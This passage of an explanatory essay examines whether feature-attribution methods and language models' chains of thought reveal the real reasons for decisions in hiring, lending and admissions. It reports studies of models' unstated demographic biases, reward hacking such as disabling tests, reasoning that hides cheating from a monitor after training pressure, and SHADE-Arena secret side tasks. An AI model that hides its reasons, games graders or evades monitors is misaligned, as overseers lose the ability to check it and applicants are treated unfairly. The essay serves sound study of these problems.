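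The same paper used images that contained both a digit and a shape. One network learned to name the digit and another the shape. The researchers chose which object determined the label, so they knew what a correct map should highlight. The maps mostly highlighted the right object and looked different from those of an untrained network.

This is the most direct of the tests, and its result favors saliency maps, but it least resembles the cases that matter for hidden factors. The planted cause sat in one place, where a map could highlight it, whereas a forbidden factor may act through thirty inputs that each have a small effect. Planting a cause also doesn't guarantee that the network relies on it, since the network may learn another cue that predicts the label equally well.

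Researchers can also change something inside a working model and observe the effect. *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* (2026) did this with 116 features of a language model, which are patterns in its computation that researchers can isolate and adjust. SHAP was moderately good at showing how much a feature mattered, with correlations of 0.26 and 0.28 in two set-ups. It was no use for showing which way a feature pushed the output, with a correlation of −0.05 in the simpler set-up. The weights of a simple linear model did much better on direction, with a correlation of 0.41. Someone investigating discrimination needs to know whether a factor helped or hurt, as well as how much it mattered.

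### When the methods disagree

Without a reliable test, analysts often run several methods and compare the results. Krishna and colleagues interviewed 25 data scientists at American technology and finance companies. Almost always, 22 of them used more than one method on the same prediction, and 21 had often seen the methods produce conflicting explanations. By this they mostly meant that the methods ranked different inputs highest, ordered the inputs differently, or differed on whether an input counted for or against the person. One interviewee had seen a past bankruptcy count towards a loan refusal in one explanation and against it in another.

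The researchers then compared six methods on four datasets. They trained a neural network on records of 4,937 defendants, with seven inputs each, to predict a commercial reoffending score. For 10 of the 15 pairs of methods, the two methods ranked the inputs in broadly opposite orders for several defendants. Disagreement was stronger on German credit records, which have twenty inputs. On news articles, most pairs agreed on both the word and its rank for fewer than one in ten of the top 11 words. On images, agreement depended on whether the methods scored regions or single pixels. LIME and Kernel SHAP largely agreed about which regions mattered (a correlation of 0.90), while the scores that two gradient methods gave to single pixels had a correlation of 0.001.

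Disagreement alone doesn't prove that any method is wrong. On defendants' records, the plain gradient consistently agreed with a smoothed version of itself, and integrated gradients agreed with the gradient multiplied by the input, but the two pairs disagreed strongly with each other. This makes sense because the plain gradient measures the effect of a small change in an input, while integrated gradients measures an input's contribution relative to a baseline. The disagreement does harm when people read both numbers as "the reason" for the output.

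Krishna and colleagues showed 25 researchers and practitioners pairs of explanations for the same defendant to see how they chose between them. Participants' main reasons were that they thought one method was better in general (33% of cases), that one explanation fitted their intuition (32%), and that they considered LIME or SHAP the right tool for tabular data (23%). Choosing by intuition means judging explanations by their plausibility, which is the wrong test if the true reason is one that nobody expects. One participant remarked that gradient times input gave importance only to age and race, and that this could indicate biased data. Participants chose that method in 7% of disagreements, compared with 67% for Kernel SHAP.

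The paper also reports that 86% of responses about everyday work described either resolving disagreements with arbitrary rules of thumb or having no way to resolve them. The responses came from 14 people, two of whom said they would use a measure of faithfulness.

### What the theory rules out

The experiments leave open whether better methods could solve the problem. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, prove that a large class of methods cannot solve it. The class consists of methods that satisfy completeness and linearity, including SHAP and integrated gradients. *Completeness* means that the attributions add up to the difference between the model's output for a person and its average or baseline output. *Linearity* means that when a model adds up separate effects of its inputs, each input's attribution depends only on that input's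 effect.

A model with one input shows the problem. Suppose a lender scores applicants on savings alone. By completeness, the attribution for savings has to be

φ = f(x) − average of f

Suppose two models score applicants by their savings. Both have an average score of 0.5 and give an applicant with $4,000 a score of 0.6, so both attribute +0.1 to her savings. An extra $1,000 would raise her score to 0.61 under one model and lower it to 0.59 under the other. She therefore can't tell from the attribution whether saving more would help.

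The average depends on how the model scores everyone else, so changing the scores of people whose savings are far from hers can give savings any attribution, even if the model stays the same for her and people similar to her. An attribution of zero therefore does not show that savings make no difference to her score, and a positive one does not show that more savings would help.

The general theorem covers models with many inputs. An auditor has two hypotheses about how the output responds to one input near a given person, and must choose between them using only the attribution. Call her lowest chance of being right, over all models that fit the first hypothesis, the specificity, and her lowest chance over all models that fit the second the sensitivity. Then

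specificity + sensitivity ≤ 1

A coin flip achieves 0.5 + 0.5 = 1, so no rule for reading the attribution is guaranteed to do better than guessing. The theorem assumes that the baseline includes values outside the neighbourhood in question, and that the model could be any of a rich set of functions. Neural networks of reasonable size meet the second assumption.

Bilodeau and colleagues tested whether this problem arises in trained models or only in a worst case that training may never produce. They trained ten neural networks on each of eight standard datasets, five of tabular data and three of images. They then checked whether attributions could show if raising an input would raise the output, and whether the output was sensitive to the input at all. They found the true answers by varying one input at a time within 10% of its range. SHAP and integrated gradients performed close to chance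 in almost every experiment. LIME and plain gradients sometimes did much better on tabular data, but every method was near chance on images.

Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025), in *Informative Post-Hoc Explanations Only Exist for Simple Functions*, reach a similar conclusion with a different method. Many functions could produce the model's output for one applicant, and an explanation rules some of them out. They call the explanation informative only if the remaining set is less complex than the original one, by a standard measure of how flexible a set of functions is. Without further assumptions, gradients and counterfactuals are uninformative about smooth functions, and SHAP is uninformative about decision trees. They become informative if the developer also guarantees, for example, that the model's trees are shallow, that its output can't change abruptly, or that a gradient explanation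 holds for everyone similar to the applicant.

This demanding standard concerns what an explanation reveals about the whole function. An applicant may only want to know about her own case, and a single counterfactual can be true and useful to her even without such a guarantee. An auditor is in a much worse position, because she wants to know how the model treats thousands of people, and the explanations don't provide that general knowledge.

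### Could two models with the same outputs differ in fairness?

Popoola and Sheppard make a broader claim about every method that uses only a model's inputs and outputs, such as LIME and Kernel SHAP. They call explanations fair if people who are alike in all relevant respects get the same kinds of explanation regardless of group. They argue that for any input-output method, some fair model and some unfair model produce identical explanations, and conclude that post-hoc methods can never certify that a model reaches its decisions fairly.

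One might object that two models with identical outputs give each person the same decision, so it is hard to say who has been wronged.

The objection doesn't apply to the proof, because the two models in it agree on every input that the explanation method tries but make different decisions about some of the people they later judge. This also makes the result narrower than it sounds. It shows that testing a model on some inputs doesn't establish what it does on others, which is true of any test on a sample. An auditor who compared the two models' decisions on the actual applicants would find the difference. The practical danger remains that an organisation can make its explanations look unbiased while its decisions stay biased.

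The objection is stronger when two models agree on every real applicant, which can happen when one feature redundantly encodes another. But if one model uses ethnicity and the other uses district, their outputs will differ as soon as a member of the ethnic group moves to another district. An auditor can still tell the models apart from their outputs alone by submitting invented applicants, such as a group member who lives outside the district.

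If two models agree on every possible input, real or invented, they treat everyone identically, and the objection succeeds. Any complaint an applicant had against one model would apply equally to the other. But one model might still estimate each person's ethnicity as an intermediate step while the other does not. That could matter to a court that cares about the grounds of a decision, or to a developer who plans to reuse part of the model. Detecting this difference requires access to the models' internals.

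The argument is therefore a good reason not to treat a clean explanation as proof of fairness, but it does not show that outputs are useless as evidence of discrimination.

### Where the methods remain useful

Post-hoc explanations are a reasonable way to look for faults. When LIME showed that a text classifier relied on the word "Posting", its developers could confirm this by removing the word and running the classifier again. A false lead would have wasted only a few minutes. But a model may depend on a suspicious input even if none appears in the explanation.

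The methods are also sound for some models and questions. When a model adds up weighted inputs, SHAP and LIME recover the weights. Bilodeau and colleagues prove that the plain gradient correctly shows whether a smooth model's output will respond to a small enough change in one input. Anyone who can run the model can check a counterfactual by submitting the altered record.

Even a perfectly faithful explanation describes only the model. In *Reliability, Faithfulness, and the Limits of Post-hoc Explanations of Opaque Scientific Models*, Oh and Jin (2026) warn scientists against using such an explanation to infer how the world works, no matter how well the model predicts.

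For a precise question, it is often better to skip the attribution and run the model repeatedly. Suppose an auditor wants to know whether changing an input by up to 5% of its range can move the output by at least 1%. If ε is the change in output that she wants to detect, δ is the largest change she makes to the input, and the output never changes more than L times as fast as the input, then n random trials detect the effect with a probability of at least

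1 − (1 − 2ε/(Lδ))ⁿ

With ε = 0.01, δ = 0.05 and L = 1, five trials are enough for a 92% chance, and the test never gives a false positive. The number of trials needed grows quickly when inputs may act together. Bilodeau and colleagues calculate that ten inputs need about 20,000 trials for a chance above 90%. At the same rate of growth, thirty inputs would need about two trillion, so an auditor who suspects a factor spread over many proxies needs some idea of where to look.

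## Do language models state the reasons behind their decisions?

A language model is a neural network trained to continue text. If an employer gives it a job description and a résumé and asks whether to interview the candidate, the model can write out its reasoning before it answers. Researchers call this text a *chain of thought*. The model produces it word by word, as it does any other text, and nothing in that process guarantees that it mentions everything that affected the answer. Still, it seems to offer an account of a single decision, in plain words and along with the decision, which post-hoc methods struggle to provide.

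### Changing one fact

Suppose a model approves a loan, and its reasoning cites the applicant's income and credit score. To find out whether her religion also mattered, a tester submits a second application that differs only in religion. If the model consistently refuses the second application, religion made the difference. If the reasoning doesn't mention religion for either application, it left out a factor that changed the decision.

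Turpin and colleagues (2023) showed that the order of the answer options, or demographic details in a prompt, can steer a model's answer without appearing in its reasoning, as Duzan and Stickland (2026) summarise in *Chain-of-Thought Monitoring Can Be Unreliable in Implicit-Influence Settings*. Duzan and Stickland took a similar approach with seven newer models that reason at length and found the same kind of pattern. Casual details, such as a patient's remark that Mercury was in retrograde, shifted the models' choices and ratings, including ratings of job candidates and patients, while the reasoning often didn't show their influence.

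The true reasons for a decision are usually unknown, but here the tester creates the difference between the two applications, so she knows what caused any change in the decision. However, she can only catch factors she thinks to change.

A single flipped decision proves little, because a model may answer a borderline case differently on a second attempt. Testers therefore use many pairs. Let b be the number of pairs in which only the first version succeeds, and c the number in which only the second does. If the fact makes no difference, the flips should go both ways about equally often. *McNemar's test* measures whether b and c are further apart than chance would explain:

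(|b − c| − 1)² / (b + c)

Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026), in *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, gave GPT-3.5, an OpenAI model from 2023, 24,024 pairs of job applications that differed only in whether the candidate's name was distinctively Black or White. Only the White-named candidate got a callback in 953 pairs, and only the Black-named candidate did in 443. McNemar's test, which compares these two counts, gives a value of about 186. Chance alone produces a value above 3.84 less than 5% of the time, so it is very unlikely to explain the gap. But the difference in callback rates is only 510/24,024, or 2.1 percentage points.

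### Hiring with realistic instructions

Earlier audits found that telling a model not to discriminate was enough to remove racial and gender gaps from its hiring decisions. Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, tested whether this still worked with more realistic prompts. They varied the names and pronouns on 111 real information technology résumés to signal a Black or White, male or female candidate. Every prompt included one of four warnings against bias.

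With a bare prompt, the gaps were close to zero. The researchers then added material that a real employer might include, such as the company's name, a description of its culture from its careers page, or an instruction to accept only the top 10% of candidates. Interview rates for otherwise identical candidates then differed by up to 12 percentage points. In one open model, Mistral Small 24B, the racial gap grew from 2 points to 11. Wherever gaps appeared, they favoured Black over White candidates and women over men. Gaps of similar size remained when the researchers deleted the passages about diversity from the text of Meta's careers page.

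Karvonen and Marks searched the reasoning of three commercial models for words related to race or gender, and had another model review it. They found no mention of either as a reason. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because the prompt asked for only one or two sentences of reasoning, and an answer that short leaves out most of what matters about any candidate.

A second check, of Claude 4 Sonnet, is more convincing. The model wrote much longer reasoning and recommended interviews for Black and female candidates 10 to 11 percentage points more often. For the 63 résumés where the decision flipped with the candidate's race or gender, the reasoning again never acknowledged either. One of these résumés described a long career in military IT. When the candidate was named Tamika Williams, the model judged the skills transferable and recommended an interview. When the name was Todd Baker,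 it recommended rejection, citing the lack of experience at a modern technology company. Either explanation would seem reasonable to a reader who saw only that one.

Removing names does not solve the problem. In another experiment, Karvonen and Marks made the résumés anonymous and added a line about membership of a college's alumni network. The college was either historically Black (Howard or Morehouse) or predominantly White with broadly similar academic standing (Georgetown or Emory). Open models favoured candidates from the historically Black colleges. A college can signal other things besides race, but the gap shrank when the researchers edited the models' internal representation of race, which they had located using unrelated examples, so the college was acting at least partly as a proxy for race.

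### Unverbalised bias

Karvonen and Marks tested race and gender because they already suspected that these affected models' decisions. In *Biases in the Blind Spot*, Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026) built an automatic search for factors that nobody has suggested in advance. It looks for what they call *unverbalised biases*, factors that systematically shift a model's decisions but do not appear as a justification in its reasoning. "Bias" here means any systematic shift, whether or not it is unfair.

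A factor must meet two conditions. First, adding or removing it must shift decisions more in one direction than the other, according to McNemar's test. Second, when adding or removing it flips a decision, it must be cited in the model's reasoning no more than 30% of the time. Paraphrasing the factor or calling it irrelevant counts as citing it, but merely repeating it in a summary of the application does not.

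The search has five steps:

1. A language model reads 30 applications and proposes factors that might influence a decision.
2. A language model writes two versions of each application, one with the factor and one without it.
3. Another check discards factors whose two versions also differ in other important ways.
4. The search drops any factor that the reasoning already cites in more than 30% of ordinary decisions.
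5. The remaining factors go through the two-part test on larger and larger batches of applications.

The third step removed 42% of the proposed factors. One was résumé length, because the versions meant to test it also added or removed real accomplishments. Testing dozens of factors will make some look significant by chance, so Arcuschin and colleagues divided the usual 5% significance threshold by the number of factors tested.

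They applied the method to seven models released in 2025: two sizes of Google's Gemma 3, Gemini 2.5 Flash, GPT-4.1, Grok 4.1 Fast, QwQ-32B and Claude Sonnet 4. The models decided whether to interview candidates for a job (1,336 résumés), approve loans (2,500 invented applications) and admit students to a selective university (1,500 invented applications). Every model had at least one unverbalised bias. The table shows how many models had each bias.

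| Who did better | Hiring | Loans | Admissions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women | 5 | 5 | 3 |
| Racial or ethnic minorities | 5 | 2 | 4 |
| Members of minority religions | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Spanish speakers | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| People who wrote flawless English | 0 | 3 | 0 |
| People who wrote formally | 0 | 2 | 0 |

A factor with a zero may still have affected decisions if the reasoning cited it. The effects ranged from 1.5 to 6.0 percentage points and averaged 3.4. No unverbalised effect favoured men or a racial majority.

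Claude Sonnet 4 showed a religious bias when deciding on loan applications. Two of the applications differed only in a sentence about the applicant's religious affiliation. The model refused one, describing his debt relative to his income as an insurmountable problem in its reasoning. It approved the other, reasoning that his creditworthiness outweighed the same debt. Over 2,500 applications, the model approved members of minority religions 3.7 percentage points more often. It cited religion in its reasoning in only 12.4% of the responses where the decision flipped.

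The same model assessed a loan application from a janitor who reported an income of $156,564. When the application described him as Caucasian, the model wrote that this figure was "exceptionally high for a janitor", raised the possibility of fraud and rejected him. When the application described him as African American, the model described the same figure as a strong income and approved him. Across the loan applications tested, specifying a minority ethnicity raised the approval rate by 6.0 percentage points, and the model's reasoning cited ethnicity in 1.7% of the decisions that flipped when ethnicity changed. An applicant reading the rejection would see a sensible concern about an implausible income, with no way to tell that the concern disappeared when the stated ethnicity changed.

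Arcuschin and colleagues also tested the search by instructing a model to favour certain applicants, either secretly or openly. The search found 34 of the 40 secret biases and correctly set aside all 40 open ones. The detector that decides whether reasoning cites a factor matched human annotators' judgments 84% of the time, and its mistakes mostly made the search miss real cases rather than report false ones. Results varied between runs. In five runs of the loan task on the smaller Gemma model, the search found a gender bias every time but a bias for minority ethnicity only twice.

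About a third of the effects have 95% confidence intervals that include zero, although all of them pass McNemar's test. Including zero is weaker evidence against an effect here because the intervals are calculated as if the two versions of each application came from unrelated people, which makes them too wide for paired data. The exact size of any one effect is still uncertain.

The Spanish result shows how hard it can be to tell what a factor stands for. QwQ-32B favoured candidates who spoke Spanish for a technology job that didn't require it. The researchers ran smaller tests on four other models to find out whether languages in general helped. Spanish raised interview rates by 3.5 to 5.0 points, while French and German made little difference. Spanish may have been a proxy for ethnicity, but these tests used only 200 pairs each, and the results for Mandarin were mixed.

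### Factors that the reasoning does state

Only a small minority of the factors that affected decisions were unverbalised biases, meaning factors missing from the model's stated reasoning. For QwQ-32B, 99 factors significantly affected loan decisions, and 96 of them appeared in its reasoning. For a sibling model without QwQ's additional training in reasoning, 104 of 107 did. Each model had three unverbalised biases, so the extra training did not make the reasoning noticeably more complete.

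Some factors that the models stated openly had much larger effects. In one hiring test, a local address raised the interview rate by 20 percentage points, and location appeared in the reasoning every time a decision flipped. In another, good English raised the rate by 21.5 points and appeared in the reasoning 79% of the time. The same factor can be missing from the reasoning for another kind of decision. In loan decisions, where good English mattered much less, the smaller Gemma model mentioned it in only 1% of flipped decisions.

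The label "stated" is generous, because a factor counts as stated even if it appears in the reasoning for only 31% of flipped decisions. Most factors, however, were not close to the threshold. Among 1,185 combinations of factor and model in which decisions flipped, the factor appeared in the reasoning more than half the time in 55% of combinations and at most a tenth of the time in 25%.

Models also differed in how often their reasoning cited race. For one race-related factor in university admissions, Grok 4.1 Fast cited race in its reasoning for 67.5% of ordinary decisions, compared with 6.0% for GPT-4.1 and 1.0% for Claude Sonnet 4. In its reasoning, Grok inferred applicants' ethnicity from their names and counted it in their favour because it "adds diversity value", which an auditor could read and object to. GPT-4.1 also favoured minority applicants, by 2.6 points on the same factor, but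 an auditor would seldom have noticed this from reading its reasoning.

The search found no unverbalised biases in Grok's admissions decisions, partly because of the scoring. It dropped 69 of 79 factors before testing whether they affected the decisions, because Grok's reasoning cited them so often. In loan decisions, Grok's reasoning sometimes mentioned an applicant's background and called it irrelevant, which also counts as citing it. If the background affected the decision anyway, calling it irrelevant would be more misleading than not mentioning it.

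### How a factor can work through reasoning that omits it

The model may have already reached its decision in these cases and written the stated reasoning to fit. Another possibility is that the reasoning influenced the decision, since the text comes before the answer. In the janitor's case, once the text had raised the possibility of fraud, a rejection was the natural continuation. His ethnicity may have changed the decision by changing how the text described his income. If so, the reasoning helped produce the decision but didn't mention the influence of his ethnicity.

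Rajwal, Garg and colleagues (2025) found evidence in *Do Biased Models Have Biased Thoughts?* that the reasoning a model writes influences its answer. They tested five small models on questions designed to expose stereotypes. A typical question describes two people from different groups and asks which of them did something wrong. The correct answer is that there isn't enough information to tell. When the researchers inserted unbiased reasoning into the prompt, all five models gave fairer answers, and biased reasoning had the opposite effect.

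They also measured whether biased reasoning and biased answers went together. For age, nationality and socioeconomic status, the correlations ranged from about 0.30 to 0.56, and no model reached 0.6 for any type of bias. A model could therefore give a biased answer after unobjectionable reasoning, or an unbiased answer after biased reasoning. But the labels were crude, because another language model judged whether the reasoning was biased and the researchers counted every wrong answer as biased. Errors in either label would weaken the measured correlation, so the true correlation may be stronger.

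Asking for reasons can also change the decision. When Karvonen and Marks added Meta's company information to the prompt and asked three commercial models for only a yes or no, racial gaps of 6 to 9 points appeared. The gaps disappeared when the models first wrote a brief justification, but returned when the prompt also required a highly selective choice.

### Which groups do better

The direction of these effects varies between language models. Gao and colleagues ran the same hiring test on 14 models. GPT-3.5, the only one from 2023, favoured White-named and male candidates. Among the later models, every significant racial gap favoured Black-named candidates and every significant gender gap favoured women, while several models showed no clear gap. The prompt allowed only a one-word answer, so this audit can't show whether the models would have given race or gender as a reason.

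Arcuschin and colleagues suggest that safety training meant to prevent discrimination may have overcorrected, but they have no direct evidence for this. Recent models do not favour every disadvantaged group, however. *AI Alignment Amplifies the Role of Race, Gender, and Disability in Hiring* (2026) reports that models favoured female and Black candidates in hiring decisions but penalised disabled ones.

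Whether a model states its reasons depends partly on the task. In *Language Models Change Facts Based on the Way You Talk* (Kearney, Binns and Gal, 2025), two open models recommended starting salaries to users with identical qualifications. The models could infer each user's identity only from an earlier conversation on another subject. They recommended lower salaries to non-White users than to White users, and higher salaries to women than to men, but gave only a number. In *Whose doctor does the AI recommend?* (2026), names affected which physician a model chose, but only 0.01% of responses mentioned demographic attributes unprompted.

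Some audits find no differences between groups that would need explaining. Vohra and Ravikiran (2026), in *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, sent 40,726 requests about hiring, lending and medical triage to five current models, including GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5, varying only the names. None of their 36 planned comparisons between groups showed a reliable difference. In yes/no hiring decisions, the gap between Black-named and White-named candidates was 0.2 percentage points, and the margin of error rules out gaps as large as those Arcuschin and colleagues found.

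This may mean that newer models are fairer, but the prompts were minimal, and Karvonen and Marks had also found almost no bias with minimal prompts. The models could also recognise an obvious test. When they had to rank identical applications under different names, they described the task as a test of fairness or bias 89% of the time, compared with 2% when the applications also differed in quality. The absence of a gap when quality differed is therefore more informative, although the lending and triage tests of this kind were too imprecise to rule out small effects.

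### The case for self-explanations

All the tests so far look for omissions. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (Mayne, Kang and colleagues, 2026) instead measures how much a model's explanation reveals. If an explanation describes how a model decides, it should help an observer predict the model's decisions in similar cases.

Mayne and colleagues tested 18 models on heart disease, diabetes, breast cancer, staff turnover, income, bank marketing and moral dilemmas. A model answered a question about one person and explained its answer. Another model, acting as the observer, then predicted the first model's answer about a similar person, once with the explanation and once without it. In every task except the moral dilemmas, the second person came from the same dataset as the first and differed in no more than two respects. Over 7,000 pairs of questions, the researchers calculated

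gain = (accuracy with the explanation − accuracy without it) / (1 − accuracy without it)

If the observer is right 70% of the time without the explanation and 80% with it, the explanation has eliminated a third of the errors, a gain of 33% (0.10/0.30). Every model's explanations helped on average, with gains between 11% and 37%.

An explanation that helps an observer predict what a model will do next may not come from the model's actual decision process, since any sensible account of the answer might help. To test this, Mayne and colleagues replaced each explanation with one written by a different model that had given the same answer. The substitutes provided about nine-tenths of the predictive benefit. The models' own explanations did better by only 1.7 to 4.3 percentage points, which suggests that they contain some information about the model that an outsider would miss.

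About 5% to 15% of explanations, depending on the model, led every observer to the wrong prediction. In one moral dilemma, doing nothing would kill four men and swerving would kill four women. GPT-5.2 chose to do nothing and explained that it would follow the principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and women, it chose to swerve.

In the income task, changing a protected attribute (race, sex or age) made a misleading explanation no more likely than usual, but changing education or occupation did. Mayne and colleagues conclude that the failures mostly reflect the difficulty of describing how the most relevant factors combine, not an attempt to hide social bias.

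### How both can be right

An explanation can be a good guide to most of a model's decisions and still leave out a factor that changes some of them. Suppose that changing an applicant's religion flips a lender's decision in 4% of cases, and that the explanation leaves out religion but describes everything else perfectly. Even if religion differs in every pair of applications, an observer who relies on the explanation will predict 96% of the decisions correctly. If she would have been right 70% of the time without it, the explanation eliminates 26 of the 30 percentage points of error, or 87%. That is far higher than any model achieved in the real tests.

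Arcuschin and colleagues searched specifically for omissions, discarding the factors that a model's reasoning usually cites and reporting the rest. Before that filtering, their evidence resembles that of Mayne and colleagues, since QwQ-32B's reasoning cited 96 of the factors that significantly affected its loan decisions and left out three. The two studies differ mainly in whether they count the cited factors or the omitted ones.

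A developer who wants to know roughly how a model weighs income against debt can learn a lot from its explanations, but an auditor who has to establish whether religion affects lending can't rely on them. This is because a shift of 3.7 percentage points barely changes average predictability but amounts to 37 decisions in every thousand.

The finding that explanations did not especially hide race, sex and age also needs careful interpretation, because it comes from a task in which models guessed people's incomes from 1994 American census data. Sex and race help predict income in that data, and nobody had told the models to ignore them. In Karvonen and Marks's hiring tests, by contrast, every prompt warned against bias, so an explanation that cited race as a reason would have gone against the instructions. Mayne and colleagues leave open whether explanations remain as informative when a model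 has an incentive to misreport its reasons.

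## Does training teach models to leave out their reasons?

Language models leave out some of their reasons even when there is no penalty for stating them, and training can give them an incentive to leave out more. Developers train many current models by *reinforcement learning*, in which a model attempts a task, a grader (usually a program or another model) scores the attempt, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. *Reward hacking* occurs when a model scores well in a way its developers did not intend, for example by disabling the tests that check its code instead of fixing the code.

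### A penalty on words

Suppose a model can do a task in two ways, using a disfavoured strategy that earns a reward of 1 or an endorsed one that earns 0.6 (all numbers here are invented). To discourage the first, the developer adds a grader that reads the chain of thought and deducts 0.5 whenever the model states the disfavoured reason. Working without stating it lowers the reward by 0.1, because writing the steps down helps a little.

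| What the model does | No penalty | Penalty of 0.5 for stating the reason | Same penalty, but silence costs 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uses the disfavoured strategy and states it | 1.0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Uses the disfavoured strategy without stating it | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.5 |
| Uses the endorsed strategy | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 |

Without the penalty, the model does best by using the disfavoured strategy openly. With the penalty, it does best by using that strategy without stating it, which scores 0.9. The endorsed strategy scores highest only in the last column, where leaving the strategy unstated sharply lowers the score. Raising the penalty from 0.5 to 100 would make no difference, because the penalty never applies to the unstated version. Penalising what a model writes changes what it does only when it needs to write those words to do the task.

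This requires no intention to deceive, as with the lender's model after the lender deleted ethnicity from the data. But the argument holds only if training finds the option with the highest reward, and a model that never happens to leave out its reasons can't be rewarded for doing so.

The developer could instead deduct 0.5 for the act, whether or not the model states it. The disfavoured strategy would then earn at most 0.5, less than the endorsed one. But this only works if the grader can recognise the act. If it catches only half the cases, the average deduction is 0.25, and the disfavoured strategy still earns more than the endorsed one, with 0.75. Even then, the model would have no reason to leave the act out of its chain of thought, since doing so would still reduce its reward by 0.1.

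### When a model needs the words

Leaving reasoning out of its text hurts a model's performance more on some tasks than on others. A language model does a limited amount of computation for each word it produces, so it has to use its text to carry out a long calculation in which each step depends on the last. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, relies on this in its *Alignment Risk Update: Claude Mythos Preview* (2026). The company has little confidence that any leading model fully reports its reasoning, but it makes the weaker claim that if Mythos Preview does not legibly discuss a topic in its text, it is probably not doing sophisticated step-by-step reasoning about that topic.

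Two findings suggest that the model uses its written reasoning. It does better on software and mathematics when it can reason at length, and replacing its reasoning with a paraphrase did not hurt its results on mathematics problems. The second finding suggests that the model relied on the ordinary meaning of the text rather than a private code in the wording. However, the model also benefits slightly from meaningless filler text, so it can do some computation unrelated to what it writes. Anthropic considers that kind of computation much weaker.

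This is more reassuring about long projects than about loans. Judging a short application may take few steps, so leaving out a reason probably makes the task almost no harder. Claude Sonnet 4 favoured members of minority religions while seldom citing religion. A bank that penalised its model for mentioning religion could therefore expect fewer mentions and much the same decisions.

### What happened when OpenAI penalised reasoning

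The best-known experiment is in OpenAI's *Detecting misbehavior in frontier reasoning models* (2025). OpenAI was training a model to write code that passed a set of tests, and used a second model, GPT-4o, to monitor it for cheating. GPT-4o caught far more cheating when it could read the model's chain of thought than when it saw only the model's actions, because the model often wrote plainly that it was going to cheat.

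The researchers then used the monitor as a grader, giving a model less reward whenever its reasoning looked suspect. The penalised model cheated less than an unpenalised one and solved more tasks honestly. But it still cheated, and the monitor missed almost all of the remaining cheating.

The penalty had both of the effects in the table. Some of the cheating may have disappeared because the model needed to work it out in writing, although this explanation was not tested in the experiment. The monitor used for the penalty saw only the reasoning, so an inspector who also looked at the model's changes to the code could have found cheating that the reasoning left out.

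OpenAI recommends that developers avoid putting strong training pressure on a model's chain of thought. It found that light pressure could improve both performance and conduct, but warns that developers would struggle to tell when the model had begun to leave things out of its reasoning. If the raw reasoning is unfit for customers, a separate model can summarise it or clean it up. A bank could then give a refused borrower the edited version and keep the original for its auditors. The edited version would be a post-hoc explanation, so it might not reflect the real reasons for the refusal.

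### Grading only the answer

*Output Supervision Can Obfuscate the Chain of Thought* (2026) finds that showing graders only a model's answers does not always stop the model from learning to hide its reasons. A model that learns to produce acceptable-looking answers may generalise and produce acceptable-looking reasoning too. And because the model writes its reasoning before its answer, the reasoning affects the answer's score, so training on that score can also shape the reasoning.

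As an example of the second mechanism, a lending model might reason about an applicant and then write a memo. A grader that sees only the memo deducts 0.5 if it mentions her neighbourhood. If the memo mentions the neighbourhood 60% of the time when the reasoning does, and 10% of the time when it doesn't, the average deduction is 0.30 in the first case and 0.05 in the second. Reasoning that omits the neighbourhood therefore earns 0.25 more on average, so training reinforces it even though the grader never sees the reasoning. The neighbourhood may still affect the decision.

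The paper also introduces two mitigations, one for each mechanism. Together they gave a better combination of task performance and monitorable reasoning than ordinary training did. Developers can therefore grade answers and still keep the reasoning informative, but hiding the reasoning from the grader is not enough by itself.

### Accidental exposure at Anthropic

In April 2026 Anthropic disclosed that a technical error had given the code that calculates rewards access to the chain of thought in about 8% of Claude Mythos Preview's reinforcement-learning episodes. The error affected tasks in operating a computer through its screen, office work, and a small set of science and mathematics problems. It had also affected two earlier models, Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6.

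The company's August 2026 risk report revised the figures and added more models. According to passages quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), the estimate is now 5.1% for Mythos Preview, 2.7% for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, and between 0.2% and 1.4% for three versions of Opus. The new figures count episodes that Anthropic actually trained on, which may be why the one for Mythos Preview is lower than before. Mowshowitz calls them all lower bounds, and Anthropic acknowledges that it has previously thought the problem was almost solved and then found more leaks. Webull, a trading platform, reports that new controls are meant to bring the share below 0.1%.

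A grader that can see the reasoning may penalise it, ignore it, or reward it for being clear. *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes*, by the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, suggests changing only the reasoning in a sample of attempts to see whether the scores change. Redwood estimates that a few hours of work would have revealed the fault in the earlier models.

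There are signs of an effect on Mythos Preview. In a test called SHADE-Arena, a model is told to complete a secret side task without a monitor noticing. Mythos Preview succeeded in 3.8% of attempts with long chains of thought, compared with about 0% for earlier models, though a second test of this kind showed no clear change. According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic now believes that the exposure made the model's reasoning substantially harder to monitor, but sees no evidence that the reasoning became less faithful. Both can be true because SHADE-Arena measures whether a model can keep something out of its reasoning when told to, not how often it does so in ordinary work.

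Even the link to SHADE-Arena is uncertain. Mythos Preview is also much more capable than its predecessors, and we would need a copy trained without the error to tell whether the error or the added capability was responsible. Redwood Research suspects that Anthropic's models reveal less of their reasoning than OpenAI's, but that these accidents are not the main cause. It thinks a more important cause is that the models don't distinguish sharply between reasoning and answers, so training on answers also affects the reasoning. It also thinks this sort of training mostly makes a model less likely to write down what it doesn't need to, without making it better at solving problems without writing out its reasoning.

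When graders see a model's chain of thought during training, the effects may carry over to later models. Anthropic starts training new models partly on transcripts of older ones, including their reasoning, so a new model could learn to leave out its reasons even if its own graders never saw a chain of thought.

### Learning what the grader rewards

A model may also learn to track the grader's approval itself. Developers disfavour this metric, but unusually, it agrees with what they want whenever the grader judges correctly. Good results therefore don't show whether the model is tracking approval, just as they didn't show that the pneumonia model was recognising hospitals.

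Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, found a way to separate the two. They define *reward-seeking* as the degree to which a model's behaviour depends on what it believes the grader rewards. To measure it, they took two copies of a model and trained each on thousands of invented documents, such as memos and news articles. In one copy's documents, the grader preferred one style of code and users preferred another. In the other copy's documents, the preferences were reversed. The measure is

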